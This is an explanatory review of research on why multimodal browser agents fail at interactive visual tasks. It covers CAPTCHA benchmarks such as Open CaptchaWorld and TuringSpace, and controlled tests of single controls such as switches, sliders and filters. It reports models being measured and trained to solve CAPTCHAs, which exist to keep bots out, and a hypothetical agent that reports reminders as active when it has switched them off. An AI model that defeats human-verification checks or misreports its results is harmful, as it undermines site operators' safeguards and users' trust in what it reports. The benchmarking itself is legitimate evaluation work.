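# How multimodal browser agents fail on interactive visual tasks: overthinking, over-segmentation and interface misunderstanding

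## How browser agents see and act, and what the three failures are

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. Given an instruction such as "book the 9:40 train", it looks at the page, chooses a click or a keystroke, looks at the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Many of these agents run on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input, so they can work from screenshots. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) named three ways in which such agents go wrong: overthinking, over-segmentation and interface misunderstanding.

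### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's developer guide includes a very simple practice page with the heading "Parcel pickup", a line about order 1042, and a closed control labelled "Show pickup details". The task is to find the locker number and the pickup code, neither of which is visible.

The software around the model, called the harness, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model generates reasoning in text ("the code is probably behind that control") and then an action, a left click at a pair of coordinates. The harness performs the click in a real browser and takes a new screenshot, which shows locker 18 and code 6249. The model reads them and answers. OpenAI's harness allows at most six requests to the model, and it checks the page directly to confirm that the details are open before it reports success.

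Working harnesses offer more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the interface through which Claude models control a screen, lists 17 tools, including ones for typing, scrolling, zooming in on a region, and dragging from one point to another. Coordinates count pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The model can request several actions in one turn, and the harness runs them in order and stops at the first that fails. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when the run reaches its step limit. An agent that wastes steps may therefore fail because it runs out of them. A trace is the full record of one attempt, including its screenshots, reasoning and actions.

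Luo and colleagues model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The page has a state *s* that the agent never sees directly. The agent receives an observation *o* (the screenshot), infers a belief *b* about the state, and picks an action *a*. The action moves the page to a new state, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and the new state produces the next screenshot. The agent aims to maximise its expected reward, which comes from solving the task.

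Most of the trouble comes from the gap between *s* and *o*. The parcel page hid its code behind a closed panel, and other pages put important content below the visible area. The operating system draws some dropdown menus, which never appear in a capture of the browser window. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) points out that the model then seems to fail at a menu it cannot see. The same guide calculates that a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display shrinks to roughly 5 pixels when the harness scales the picture down to 1280 by 720. Agents also get only occasional still views of a page, so a progress bar or a pulsing error message can come and go between two of them, as Vardanyan (2025) notes in *Building Browser Agents*, writing as the founder of a company that runs a browser agent.

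Even a sharp, complete screenshot can leave it unclear what state the page is in. A filter menu may show "Late" as the chosen value although the table below won't be filtered until someone presses Apply. The agent has to infer whether the filter has been applied, and it is sensible to act and then check the result. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to examine a new screenshot after every step.

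### Three ways to show a page to an agent

A screenshot is only one way for an agent to see a page. In *ComponentBench*, a set of tests on single interface controls, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in three formats within one harness.

An accessibility tree is a text list of the page's elements with their roles, labels and states, which browsers build for screen readers. In the sample from Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, one entry reads `button "Search" [ref_4]`. The model asks to click ref_4, and the harness finds the element. The format is compact: Vardanyan's example is a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of the page's code and two entries in the tree. (Guan and colleagues give the agent a screenshot alongside the tree, so theirs is not a text-only condition.)

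But the tree's quality depends on how the page is built. Some developers leave buttons unlabelled, and Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their interface on a canvas, which exposes no separate elements. A tree can also list controls covered by an open dialog as if they were available. The amount of detail kept in the tree matters too. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints two versions of the tree for the same shop dashboard. In the longer version, the "All Store Views" button is marked as opening a menu. The shorter version omits this note, which is the only textual clue to what the button does.

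Set-of-Marks is a screenshot with numbered labels on the things the agent can choose. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for images in general. A separate segmentation model divides the image into regions, software writes a number on each one, and the vision-language model can then refer to "9" instead of producing coordinates. On web pages, the harness can usually take the boxes from the page's code instead. The method works well with a handful of buttons, but Vardanyan found that on a calendar where every day is a 24-pixel cell, the labels overlap until the picture is unreadable.

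Pixel control strips all of that away. The agent gets the screenshot alone and acts by coordinates. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across desktop, mobile and web, makes this its main format because every platform can supply a screenshot, while many applications expose no clean description of their elements. The price is precision. When Vardanyan tried OpenAI's Atlas browser on a date picker in October 2025, it often missed the right day and sometimes spent several minutes on repeated attempts. (OpenAI has not disclosed how Atlas works; he inferred from its behaviour that it relied on screenshots.)

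Commercial tools now mix the formats. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, lets Claude act by element reference where the tree is usable and by coordinates where it isn't. A failure under one format may not recur under another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which format the agent used.

The formats differ mainly in how much grounding they require from the model. Grounding is turning an intended target ("the Save button") into the right place on the screen. Under pixel control the model does all of it, while with marks or a tree the model only names the right element and the harness does the rest. Grounding errors are different from misinterpreting the interface. An agent that targets Save but clicks twelve pixels to the left of it has made a grounding error, whereas one that clicks the centre of Cancel because it mistook that button for Save has misinterpreted the interface.

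### Measuring thought and success

Thinking tokens are the words, or pieces of words, that a model generates as reasoning before it acts or answers. Developers can usually raise or lower the amount with a setting called reasoning effort, which for Anthropic's models runs from low to max. The setting influences the amount but doesn't fix it, since many models also adjust their thinking to the request.

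The usual measure of success is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran three variants of each of 125 puzzles and averaged the results over the 375 attempts. They also counted the puzzles that a model solved in all three variants, which is a much stricter test. An agent that solves exactly two of the three variants of every puzzle has a pass@1 of 67% but scores zero on the stricter measure.

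### The three failures

An agent overthinks when it deliberates more than the task needs and so wastes time or makes mistakes. Suppose the task is to pick 14 March in a date picker, and the calendar is already open at March with the 14 visible. The agent writes four paragraphs about whether the week starts on Sunday and whether the site might use another time zone. This wastes a minute even if the agent then clicks 14, and it may lead the agent to click 15 instead and fail the task.

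Defining overthinking as reasoning "beyond what the task needs" requires a baseline, which is awkward to set. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the point where a correct solution first appears in a model's reasoning, then tracks how further reasoning affects correctness. Length alone is a poor guide to overthinking. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy tends to rise with the length of the reasoning, peak and then fall, and that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. But hard problems also lead to longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so the second pattern would appear to some extent even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

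Over-segmentation has two senses. Luo and colleagues used it to mean that the model breaks a task into more steps than it needs. Suppose an agent is asked to delete the two photos of the dog from an online album of twelve. A person would click both and press Delete. An over-segmenting agent plans to find the first photo, memorise its position, click it, confirm the tick mark, recall the instruction, find the second photo, and so on, perhaps taking a new screenshot each time.

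Many readers will instead take "over-segmentation" to mean dividing a picture into more regions than the task needs, because "segmentation" in computer vision ordinarily means dividing a picture into regions. In the same album, one of the twelve thumbnails might be a collage of four snapshots. An agent that treats it as four photos counts fifteen, and if the collage comes before the seventh photo, the agent also gets the seventh photo wrong. A shorter plan would not fix this. The model may not even be at fault, because under Set-of-Marks a separate program often draws the regions. We can therefore infer very little about one kind of over-segmentation from evidence about the other.

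Interface misunderstanding occurs when an agent's reasoning or actions assume something false about what a control is, what state it is in, what it does, or how the page reacts. Luo and colleagues list the term without defining it, so this definition draws on later studies of individual controls. For example, a user asks an agent to turn on email reminders. The switch is already on, but the agent reads its pale grey as "off". It clicks the switch accurately, which turns reminders off, and then reports that they are active.

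*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) breaks the toggle task into three steps: perceive the current state, infer the wanted state from the instruction, and click only if the two differ. An agent can therefore fail by leaving a switch that needed changing or by flipping one that was already right. Misunderstandings about how a page reacts are harder to spot. In one *ComponentBench* task, the agent must filter the invoices on a page with three similar tables. An agent that chooses the right values in the right table still fails if it never presses that table's own Apply button.

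In practice the failures occur together. An agent misreads the switch, notices that something seems wrong, reasons at length about why the page seems to be behaving strangely, and adds five checking steps. Its trace looks like overthinking and over-segmentation, but the misreading came first, and limiting the agent's thinking might not correct it. Much of the later research is in effect an attempt to find out how often this happens.

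### Why researchers use puzzles

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, to tell the two apart. These puzzles are also convenient tests for agents, because if people pass easily, an agent's failure can't be explained by missing expertise or an impossible task. The human players in *TuringSpace* solved 94.1% of the puzzles, in 33 seconds on average. The better puzzles also take several actions. In one, the player has to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor, see that it is stuck, pull it back and rotate it. A model could guess the answer to a multiple-choice question about the same corridor, and the question wouldn't test whether the model can use what it sees after a move.

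Each *TuringSpace* task is a program that generates fresh versions of a puzzle, so memorised answers don't help. The program also checks the final state automatically. The puzzles have no time limit and keep every necessary cue on the screen, so time pressure and hidden cues can't explain an agent's failures, as they might on ordinary pages.

That cleanliness is also the main reason for caution, because shopping sites hide content, load slowly and rarely require users to rotate objects. Puzzle sets also become outdated quickly. Ding and colleagues note that agents already solve conventional CAPTCHAs at high rates, though the best model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, still failed about a quarter of their spatial CAPTCHAs. A low score from 2025 on an older set is therefore weak evidence of what models cannot do now.

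### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Case analysis, the close reading of a few attempts, can establish that a failure occurs and what it looks like, but not how common it is. Controlled tests on single interface elements vary one factor at a time, such as the observation format or the clutter around a button, and can show what causes an agent to miss. Comparing fine and coarse splitting can show whether the number of steps or regions itself affects success. Rerunning the same tasks with more or less reasoning effort shows whether extra thinking helps a given model, but not what that thinking consists of.

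Labelled traces fill some of that gap. If the labels are reliable and the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent, the traces can show when a wrong belief first appears and whether later reasoning corrects it. Failure counts show which errors are most common in a given set of runs, but the shares depend on how the errors are classified. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sorts 3,037 failed runs into six types, and a different set of types would yield different shares. Replacing a picture with a text description of it can separate perception problems from planning problems, because a failure that persists with the text is hard to attribute to perception. Observation on live websites and with users can show whether these problems matter in ordinary use, but so much changes at once on those pages that the cause of a particular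 failure is often impossible to identify.

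## Case analysis: the CAPTCHA study that named the failures

Open CaptchaWorld grew out of a shopping agent that kept getting stuck on CAPTCHAs. Yaxin Luo, one of the two lead authors, recalls in an article from the authors' university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (*CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*, MBZUAI, 2025), that the agent could reason through complex user requests. But when it met a CAPTCHA at login or checkout, it would fail the puzzle, refresh the page and try again. Existing test suites for web agents couldn't help explain this because their makers had removed pages with CAPTCHAs. So Luo and colleagues built a benchmark made up entirely of CAPTCHAs. They released it in May 2025, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted it later that year.

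### Twenty kinds of puzzle, one try at each

The first version had 225 puzzles of 20 types. Commercial CAPTCHAs aren't open source, so human designers drew the pictures or OpenAI's GPT-4o generated them, and annotators supplied the correct answers. Some types mainly test recognition. In Select Animal, the agent picks a named animal out of a grid. Dart Count also requires arithmetic, because the agent has to choose the picture in which the darts add up to a target number. Other types require mouse control. The agent has to drag a piece to a target position in Slide Puzzle and hold a button down for a set time in Hold Button.

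The study tested nine models through Browser Use, an open-source harness, without giving them worked examples. Each run covered every puzzle type once. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The table gives the models' results, and its last column counts the types that a separate table in the paper marks as solved at least once.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cost | Types marked solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | $66.40 | 7 |
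| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | $16.70 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | $18.10 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | $18.70 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | $7.30 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.0% | $9.30 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | $21.90 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | $25.80 | 4 |
| o1 | 5.0% | $94.60 | 5 |

OpenAI trained both o3 and the older o1 to reason at length before answering. They were the two most expensive models in the test, but o3 scored highest and o1, the most expensive, scored lowest. The high cost of o1 is weak evidence of overthinking, because providers charge different prices per token and an agent that takes many steps also incurs the cost of processing many screenshots.

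### Reasoning depth

The argument about overthinking rests on a different measurement. To describe how demanding a puzzle is, Luo and colleagues count the steps it takes. They define the "CAPTCHA Reasoning Depth" of a puzzle *T* as the smallest number of atomic steps, whether of reasoning or of action, that a human or a model needs to solve it:

*D*(*T*) = Σ 1[*s*ᵢ ∈ *S*(*T*)], summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

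Here *S*(*T*) is the set of steps the puzzle needs, and each *s*ᵢ is a step from a fixed checklist. The bracket equals 1 if the puzzle needs that step and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula counts the steps needed. Clicking on a fox among other animals has a depth of 2 because the solver has to find the fox and then click it.

The checklist has 31 entries. Ten are visual, such as counting the objects in a scene or interpreting a map key. Ten are cognitive, such as planning the order of assembly, working out a rotation angle before acting, or memorising a short cue. Ten are motor steps, such as a single click or one drag from grab to release. The last is observing the puzzle after it changes by itself. Annotators solved a sample of the puzzles while naming each step aloud, and the researchers averaged their step counts. The mean count, or depth, was 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

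The measure is less precise than its notation makes it look. Four clicks count once if the sum runs over the checklist, where "single left-click on a target" appears once, but four times if it runs over everything a person does. The measure is also defined as a minimum, whereas the annotators counted what they actually did, so an annotator who pauses to double-check adds a step even though the puzzle is no harder.

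### The icon puzzle

Luo and colleagues then asked o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate the depth of each type and found that the models tended to list more steps than people did. Their worked example is a puzzle in which the player clicks four icons in the order shown in a small reference picture.

The human annotator reads the order (duck, umbrella, key, tree), finds those icons in the main picture, clicks them in that order and submits the answer. The annotator rates the depth as 3, apparently without counting the submission. o3's answer gives a depth of 5: recognise the icons, memorise their order, plan the clicks, carry them out, and check the page's feedback after each one. From this and similar answers, the researchers conclude that models "overthink by breaking tasks into fine-grained, literal steps", while people compress the familiar parts. They suggest two explanations, neither of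 which they tested: people draw on a lifetime of similar puzzles, while a model starts each conversation afresh and treats every instruction and interface element as equally important.

The example can't support that conclusion, because the researchers had asked o3 to estimate how many steps *a human* would need, with the checklist as a reference, and to explain its estimate. o3 wasn't solving the puzzle or describing how it would solve it, whereas the annotators were solving puzzles and talking as they went. The checklist includes "Memorize a short cue for later recall", so it is hardly surprising that memorising appeared in o3's answer. Listing many steps also doesn't necessarily mean that o3 would solve the puzzle slowly.

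o3 didn't split the task all that finely either. If it had counted each recognition, each click and each check separately, its total would have been 14. Its description mentions clicking the icons "one by one", but in the tally this is a single step, just as it is for the human. The difference between 3 and 5 comes from how the two sort the work into steps, and from o3's decision to count memorising, planning and checking.

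The two also worked from different pictures; o3's showed a light bulb, a football, a briefcase and a globe. This probably matters little because both puzzles have four icons, but it would have been easy to give both the same one.

Luo and colleagues give no separate evidence of overthinking. Their conference poster lists "Over-segmentation / overthinking" as a single item, and their paper treats splitting a task finely as a way of overthinking it. They report no count of thinking tokens and no comparison of the same model with more and less reasoning. A depth estimate would not distinguish an agent that splits a task into many steps and thinks very little at each from one that takes a single step after pages of deliberation.

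If anything, the successful run that the paper prints in detail suggests the opposite. In that run, o3 solves an Image Matching puzzle. At each step it assesses the current state, updates its notes, sets the next goal and moves to the next picture, until it finds the match and submits. The poster describes this kind of goal tracking and state monitoring as typical of successful runs. So the study treats checking the page after every click as over-segmentation in the icon example but as good practice here.

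MBZUAI goes further and describes the extra steps as extra opportunities to go wrong in practice. That is plausible. If each step had an independent 2% chance of ruining the attempt, 5-step attempts would fail about 10% of the time and 14-step attempts about 25%. But a checking step can also catch a mistake, and the study did not relate the number of steps in actual runs to success. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) later did so for puzzles of this kind in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* and found that more steps were weakly associated with success.

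### Three ways o3 failed

The close reading of real attempts is more persuasive. Luo and colleagues examined the behaviour of o3, their representative model, on all 20 CAPTCHA types and sorted its failures into three patterns, with one published example of each.

In Place Dot, the agent has to put a dot at the end of a car's path. o3 stated this goal correctly but repeatedly clicked near the middle of the path. The researchers attribute the failure to limited visual perception, while MBZUAI presents it as a problem of precision, with clicks landing a few dozen pixels from the target. The first explanation implies that o3 couldn't see where the path ends, and the second that it saw the end but made a grounding error. Which is right can't be determined from the clicks alone, though asking o3 to describe what lies at the end of the path might have helped.

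On Slide Puzzle, o3 failed at execution. It again identified what the puzzle required, but it could not work out and perform the exact drag. It moved the piece back and forth around the notch without settling on the right position.

In Object Match, the strangest of the three, the task is to match the number of objects in one picture to the number in a reference picture. o3 based its answer on file names such as "image19.png" and on text in the page's code instead of counting the objects. File names don't appear in a screenshot, so the agent must have received more than a screenshot. Ding and colleagues list Open CaptchaWorld among the benchmarks that expose the structure of the page to the agent. Under pixel control, o3 might still have miscounted the objects, but file names could not have misled it, so the information supplied by the harness was part of the cause.

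None of these examples is a case of overthinking or over-segmentation as the study describes them. Luo and colleagues don't define interface misunderstanding or label any case with it. Object Match is the closest example, since o3 was wrong about which parts of the page carried useful information, but nothing in the published account suggests that it misunderstood the controls.

A few months later, the same group gave a better example, in which an agent has to drag jigsaw pieces into place. The agent attends to the right part of the page but never drags anything, and it clicks Submit at the sixth step. Liu and colleagues attribute failures like this one to misreading what the interface allows, to weak grounding or to stopping too early. Nobody could choose among those explanations from a single trace unless it included a clear statement of what the agent believed about the pieces.

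### How much the scores can bear

With 20 puzzles in a run, each puzzle is worth five percentage points, and o3 solved only three more than either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61% for 8 successes out of 20 and about 11% to 47% for 5 out of 20, so a second run could easily have changed the order. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues repeat the two headline figures, 40.0% and 93.3%, in the abstract of the conference version.

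Some of the other numbers in the May 2025 preprint don't fit together. Twenty single attempts can't produce GPT-4o's score of 5.7%. o1's score implies that it solved one puzzle in 20, but the table of solved types has five marks for it, as many as for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra attempts outside the scored run could explain that, but not why o3 and DeepSeek-V3 have too few marks. With eight successes on eight different types, o3 should have at least eight marks, but it has seven. DeepSeek-V3 should have at least four and has two. The score and the number of marks agree for only four of the nine models.

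The text also contradicts the table. Luo and colleagues write that no model solved Path Finder or Hold Button, but the table marks Path Finder as solved by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Hold Button as solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their next paragraph also singles out Claude 3.7 Sonnet for solving Hold Button. Object Match is listed among the types that o3 "consistently solves", but it is also the example of o3's misguided strategy. Both can be true if o3 attempted the type several times, but then the published failure may not come from the run that produced the 40.0% result.

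Despite these discrepancies, the main finding holds that agents did far worse than people on these puzzles in the spring of 2025. But the study is not a reliable source for which model could solve which puzzle type. The discrepancies also weaken the claim that o1 was the least cost-effective model. If o1 solved five types, it would have matched the joint second-best score, though still at the highest price.

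### What a few close readings can establish

A single well-documented attempt is enough to show that agents can fail these puzzles even when they understand the instructions. In both Place Dot and Slide Puzzle, o3 had the goal right and failed anyway, so rewriting the instructions would not have helped it. Luo had expected trouble with visual recognition, and told MBZUAI he was surprised that the agents failed more often from a lack of "intuition" and "motor control" than from a lack of knowledge.

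Close reading also reveals unexpected failures. A researcher listing error types in advance would probably include miscounting and misclicking, but not reading the answer off a file name. A score can hide this error completely. If the file names had happened to correlate with the number of objects, o3 would have passed Object Match and appeared to have counted correctly.

The cases suggest experiments, such as rerunning Object Match with the page's code hidden or giving Slide Puzzle a wider margin for error, to see whether the failures disappear. But Luo and colleagues don't report how many of o3's failures fell into each pattern, and they chose examples only from o3 because it was the strongest model. A weaker model might fail mostly in other ways.

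### The same puzzles in 2026

Luo and colleagues enlarged the benchmark to 463 puzzles in July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since the original study. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues found that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every Select Animal puzzle, and that models solved 80–90% of the Bingo puzzles, in which the player swaps two pictures to complete a line. Select Animal was never much of an obstacle, since all nine of the 2025 models had solved it at least once. The Bingo result shows more progress, because only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku had solved it before, and o3 had not.

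In November 2026, Ding and colleagues compared nine models on Open CaptchaWorld and their own TuringSpace puzzles. They describe existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved, and all nine models failed less often on Open CaptchaWorld than on TuringSpace, but small models still struggle with the older benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, solved 26.9% of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles with thinking switched off, about what GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in 2025. After training on TuringSpace puzzles, which include none of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzle types, Qwen3.5-9B reached 36.9%, not far below o3's earlier score.

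Those comparisons across years are rough because the test has changed along with the models. Ding and colleagues dropped the ten Hold Button puzzles and ran 453 puzzles of 19 types, giving their agents screenshots and up to 50 steps per attempt. They also reworded two questions. In Dice Count, they changed the sum of the numbers "on all the dice" to the sum of the numbers on top. In Unusual Detection, they made "the animal with the wrong head" plural.

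Dice Count and Unusual Detection were among the hardest types in 2025. No model solved Dice Count, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku solved Unusual Detection. An agent that added up every visible face of the dice, or stopped after finding one animal with the wrong head, would have followed the original wording and still failed. Some of the 2025 failures on these two types may therefore be due to the questions rather than to the models' perception or reasoning, but nobody has reported how often this happened.

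## Controlled tests of single interface controls

Testing an agent on one control, such as a slider or a switch, lets researchers rule out some explanations for a failure like the undragged jigsaw piece. The agent gets one goal for that control, and a program checks whether the control ends in the right state.

### One control and one goal

ComponentBench, released by Guan and colleagues in August 2026, tests single interface controls on a large scale. It has 30 tasks for each of 97 types of component that modern websites use, from buttons to date pickers and code editors, for a total of 2,910. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the tasks and Claude Code built the pages. A person then completed every task twice, partly to catch broken ones, and needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task. The seven models tested had up to 20 steps per task.

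In the invoices task, the page has three small tables that look alike: Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table by payment status "Late" and currency "EUR", then press Apply. The checking program passes the attempt only if both filters are active in the Invoices table and the other two tables are still unfiltered.

An agent can fail here in at least four ways. It can use the wrong control, for example by filtering Orders. It can be wrong about the state, believing the status is already "Late" and leaving it alone. It can be wrong about the effect of an action, for example by pressing Escape to close the currency menu and expecting the page to keep "EUR", when the page discards the choice. Or it can choose everything correctly but never press Apply to commit the change.

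The final check detects all four errors but doesn't show what caused them. An agent that filters Orders instead of Invoices may have confused the two tables, which is an interface misunderstanding, or it may have aimed at Invoices and clicked too high, which is a grounding error.

### The same tasks with and without the accessibility tree

Researchers can learn more about an agent's failures by changing the format in which it sees the page. The table gives the pass rates for the six models that Guan and colleagues ran in both formats.

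| Model | Accessibility tree and screenshot | Screenshot only (pixel control) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% |

The seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is small and was trained specifically to operate interfaces. It ran only under pixel control, in its own harness, and passed 12.6% of the tasks.

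GPT-5 mini lost 34 percentage points without the tree on the same pages with the same instructions, so it must have understood what most of the tasks required. The tree both describes the controls in words and removes the need to aim. Set-of-Marks also removes the need to aim but adds no such text. With it, GPT-5 mini recovered most of its loss and Qwen3-VL-235B recovered very little, so GPT-5 mini seems to struggle mostly with aiming, while Qwen3-VL-235B relies on the text. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree, so agents don't always need one.

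Clutter hurts agents much more when they work only from pixels. Under pixel control, the average pass rate was 14.3 points lower on moderately cluttered pages than on clean ones, but only 0.2 points lower with the tree. Compact spacing lowered the pass rate by 13.6 points under pixel control and 4.5 with the tree. GPT-5.4 did better from pixels on clean pages (86.1% against 81.6%) but better with the tree on moderately cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%).

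These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of clutter, because each task has only one level of it. Guan and colleagues had told GPT-5.2 Pro to use clutter as one way of making tasks hard, so the cluttered tasks may also be harder in other respects. But the agents attempted the same tasks in both formats, so general difficulty should have lowered the scores with the tree as well. Most of the loss under pixel control probably comes from having to pick out a target among distractions.

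### Gestures that people find easy

Agents pass less than 60% of the tasks on nine component types that take a person two steps or fewer. They do worst at resizing a table column by dragging its border, passing 24.4% of those tasks. They pass 38.3% on window splitters, the movable bars between two panes, and 39.9% on sliders with two handles. The pass rate is 52.1% on boards of draggable cards and about 57% on drag-and-drop lists. Agents average 91.6% on buttons, tabs, links and other navigation controls.

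Guan and colleagues describe all nine types as spatial manipulation, even the browser's ordinary dropdown menu (53.1%), which needs no dragging but may be missing from the screenshot.

The averages also combine four ways of running the agents. One of them, the Browser Use harness, works through the page's code and reproduces real dragging badly. On drag-and-drop components, which include the resizable columns, agents passed 29.7% of the tasks in Browser Use, 57.4% under pixel control and 72.1% with the accessibility tree. Much of the difficulty with dragging therefore comes from the agents' tools, and the 24.4% figure would be a poor estimate of how well a model with a suitable drag command can resize a column.

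### Switches that are already right

A switch needs no dragging and usually no Apply button, so it is a cleaner test of whether an agent can read a control's state and use what it reads. In September 2025, Wu and colleagues built such a test by pairing each of 40,918 phone screenshots with two opposite instructions. If notifications are already on, the agent should click when told to "turn off notifications" and report that the task is complete when told to "turn on notifications". They kept 8,184 of the resulting 81,836 examples for testing.

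Agents far too often clicked switches that were already in the correct state. The table gives the share of cases in which this happened. In the middle columns, the agent's prompt included either a reminder to check the switch's state or the state itself.

| Model | No help | Reminded to check | Told the state | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.1% | 15.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 25.9% | – | – |
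| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 33.1% | – | – |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7% | 21.0% | 7.7% | – |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 3.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 27.8% | 42.7% | 3.5% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2% | 24.5% | 28.2% | 3.7% |

Reminding Qwen-2-VL-72B to check the switch had no effect, but telling it the switch's state removed most of its unnecessary clicks, so it had probably been checking the switch already and misreading it. OS-Atlas-7B hardly changed when told the state and improved much more when reminded to check. It failed mainly because it didn't use the state to decide whether to click. Both models make the same visible error, but better visual perception would help only Qwen.

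The percentages in the table count clicks anywhere on the screen, and many of those clicks would not have flipped the switch. When Wu and colleagues counted only clicks that landed on the switch, the rate fell to 28.7% for OS-Atlas and 3.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5's poor aim kept it from flipping many switches that were already set correctly. When a click was necessary, it decided to click 91.9% of the time but hit the switch only 15.3% of the time.

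The reminder cut GPT-5's unnecessary clicks by more than half, but its overall accuracy stayed below 50%, largely because its clicks missed their targets. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting brings no fundamental improvement therefore holds for overall accuracy but is too pessimistic about the decision to click.

For the last column, the researchers trained four open models on 73,652 examples. The training text explicitly stated the switch's current state, the wanted state and how the two compared. Overall accuracy, which requires the right action in the right place, rose by 15 to 36 points. The models also became slightly more likely to skip a click that was needed. Before training, for example, OS-Atlas wrongly declared the task complete in 1.3% of the cases that needed a click, and after training it did so in 4.2%.

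The written reasoning may contribute less to the improvement than it seems to. When Wu and colleagues removed the step of reading the current state from OS-Atlas's training text, unnecessary clicks still fell from 64.1% to 16.0%. When they removed the step of inferring the wanted state, the rate fell to 14.4%. So a model could get most of the benefit with part of the reasoning missing. Half the training examples called for no click, and OS-Atlas may have learned a great deal just from seeing that doing nothing can be correct. Wu and colleagues didn't train a version without any of the reasoning, a test that would have settled this.

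Some of the labels are also wrong. Two models, one of them Qwen-2-VL-72B, labelled the switches, and Wu and colleagues kept the labels on which both agreed. When they checked 200 by hand, 91% of the state labels were right. The trained agents matched the labels on whether to click about 96% of the time. An agent that read every switch correctly should have matched them only about 91% of the time, so the trained agents have probably learned some of the labelling models' mistakes.

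A small trial on a working Android emulator avoids this problem. Of 20 tasks, OS-Atlas completed 2 before training and 11 after, while UI-TARS went from 7 to 8. In one run before training, OS-Atlas had to turn on wifi that was already on. It misread the switch as off, clicked it, then kept turning the wifi on and off until it failed the task.

### Finding a control and setting it exactly

Sliders are also difficult because an agent can recognise a slider, know which way to move it and still miss the requested value. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *FineState-Bench* to measure how well agents find a control separately from how well they set it, using 2,257 tasks on screenshots from websites, phones and desktop programs. Their revised version (2026) has 2,209 tasks and a more careful scoring method.

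In the revised version, annotators drew one box around the whole control and a smaller one around the spot the agent must hit to produce the requested state. For a volume slider that must be set to 77.7%, the smaller box covers a short stretch of the track. The agent gives one point to locate the control and another to operate it, with no second try. The best of the eight models, UGround-7B, located 53.0% of the controls but set only 22.8% exactly. It did best on web pages, where it set 32.8% exactly.

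The models found sliders far more often than they set them correctly. UGround found 82.1% of them but set none correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 54.7% and set 11.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 23.2% and set 3.2%. The stronger models did much better on steppers, which change a number with plus and minus buttons. UGround, for example, found 96.7% and hit the right button on 80.0%. A stepper and a slider can both set a volume, so these models' trouble with sliders is unlikely to come from misunderstanding what "volume" means.

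The revised version lists 0.0% for every model on both measures for date pickers. Ji and colleagues treat such results as a weakness in selecting exact data, but it seems unlikely that a model able to find nearly every stepper can't find a single calendar. The same table has zeros throughout for dropdowns, star ratings and several other controls, and it seems to cover only part of the test. The full set has 291 sliders, but Claude's 23.2% score on sliders doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 291. It does match 22 out of 95. If that part of the test contained no date pickers, the zeros would reflect a lack of test cases rather than failures by the models.

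ComponentBench is a better source on dates. Agents passed 76.2% of its date and time tasks with the accessibility tree and 59.4% under pixel control. A picker for a range of dates and times was among the hardest components, with a 48.9% pass rate, but it also took a person 10.5 steps, most of which a single-click test couldn't assess.

Ji and colleagues also gave agents hints produced by another model. A written description of the target made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a description together with a box drawn around the right spot raised its success by about 15 points. In the 2025 version of the paper, they concluded that the main bottleneck was visual positioning. However, the box helps with more than vision, because a box drawn 77.7% of the way along a slider also spares the agent from working out where 77.7% is.

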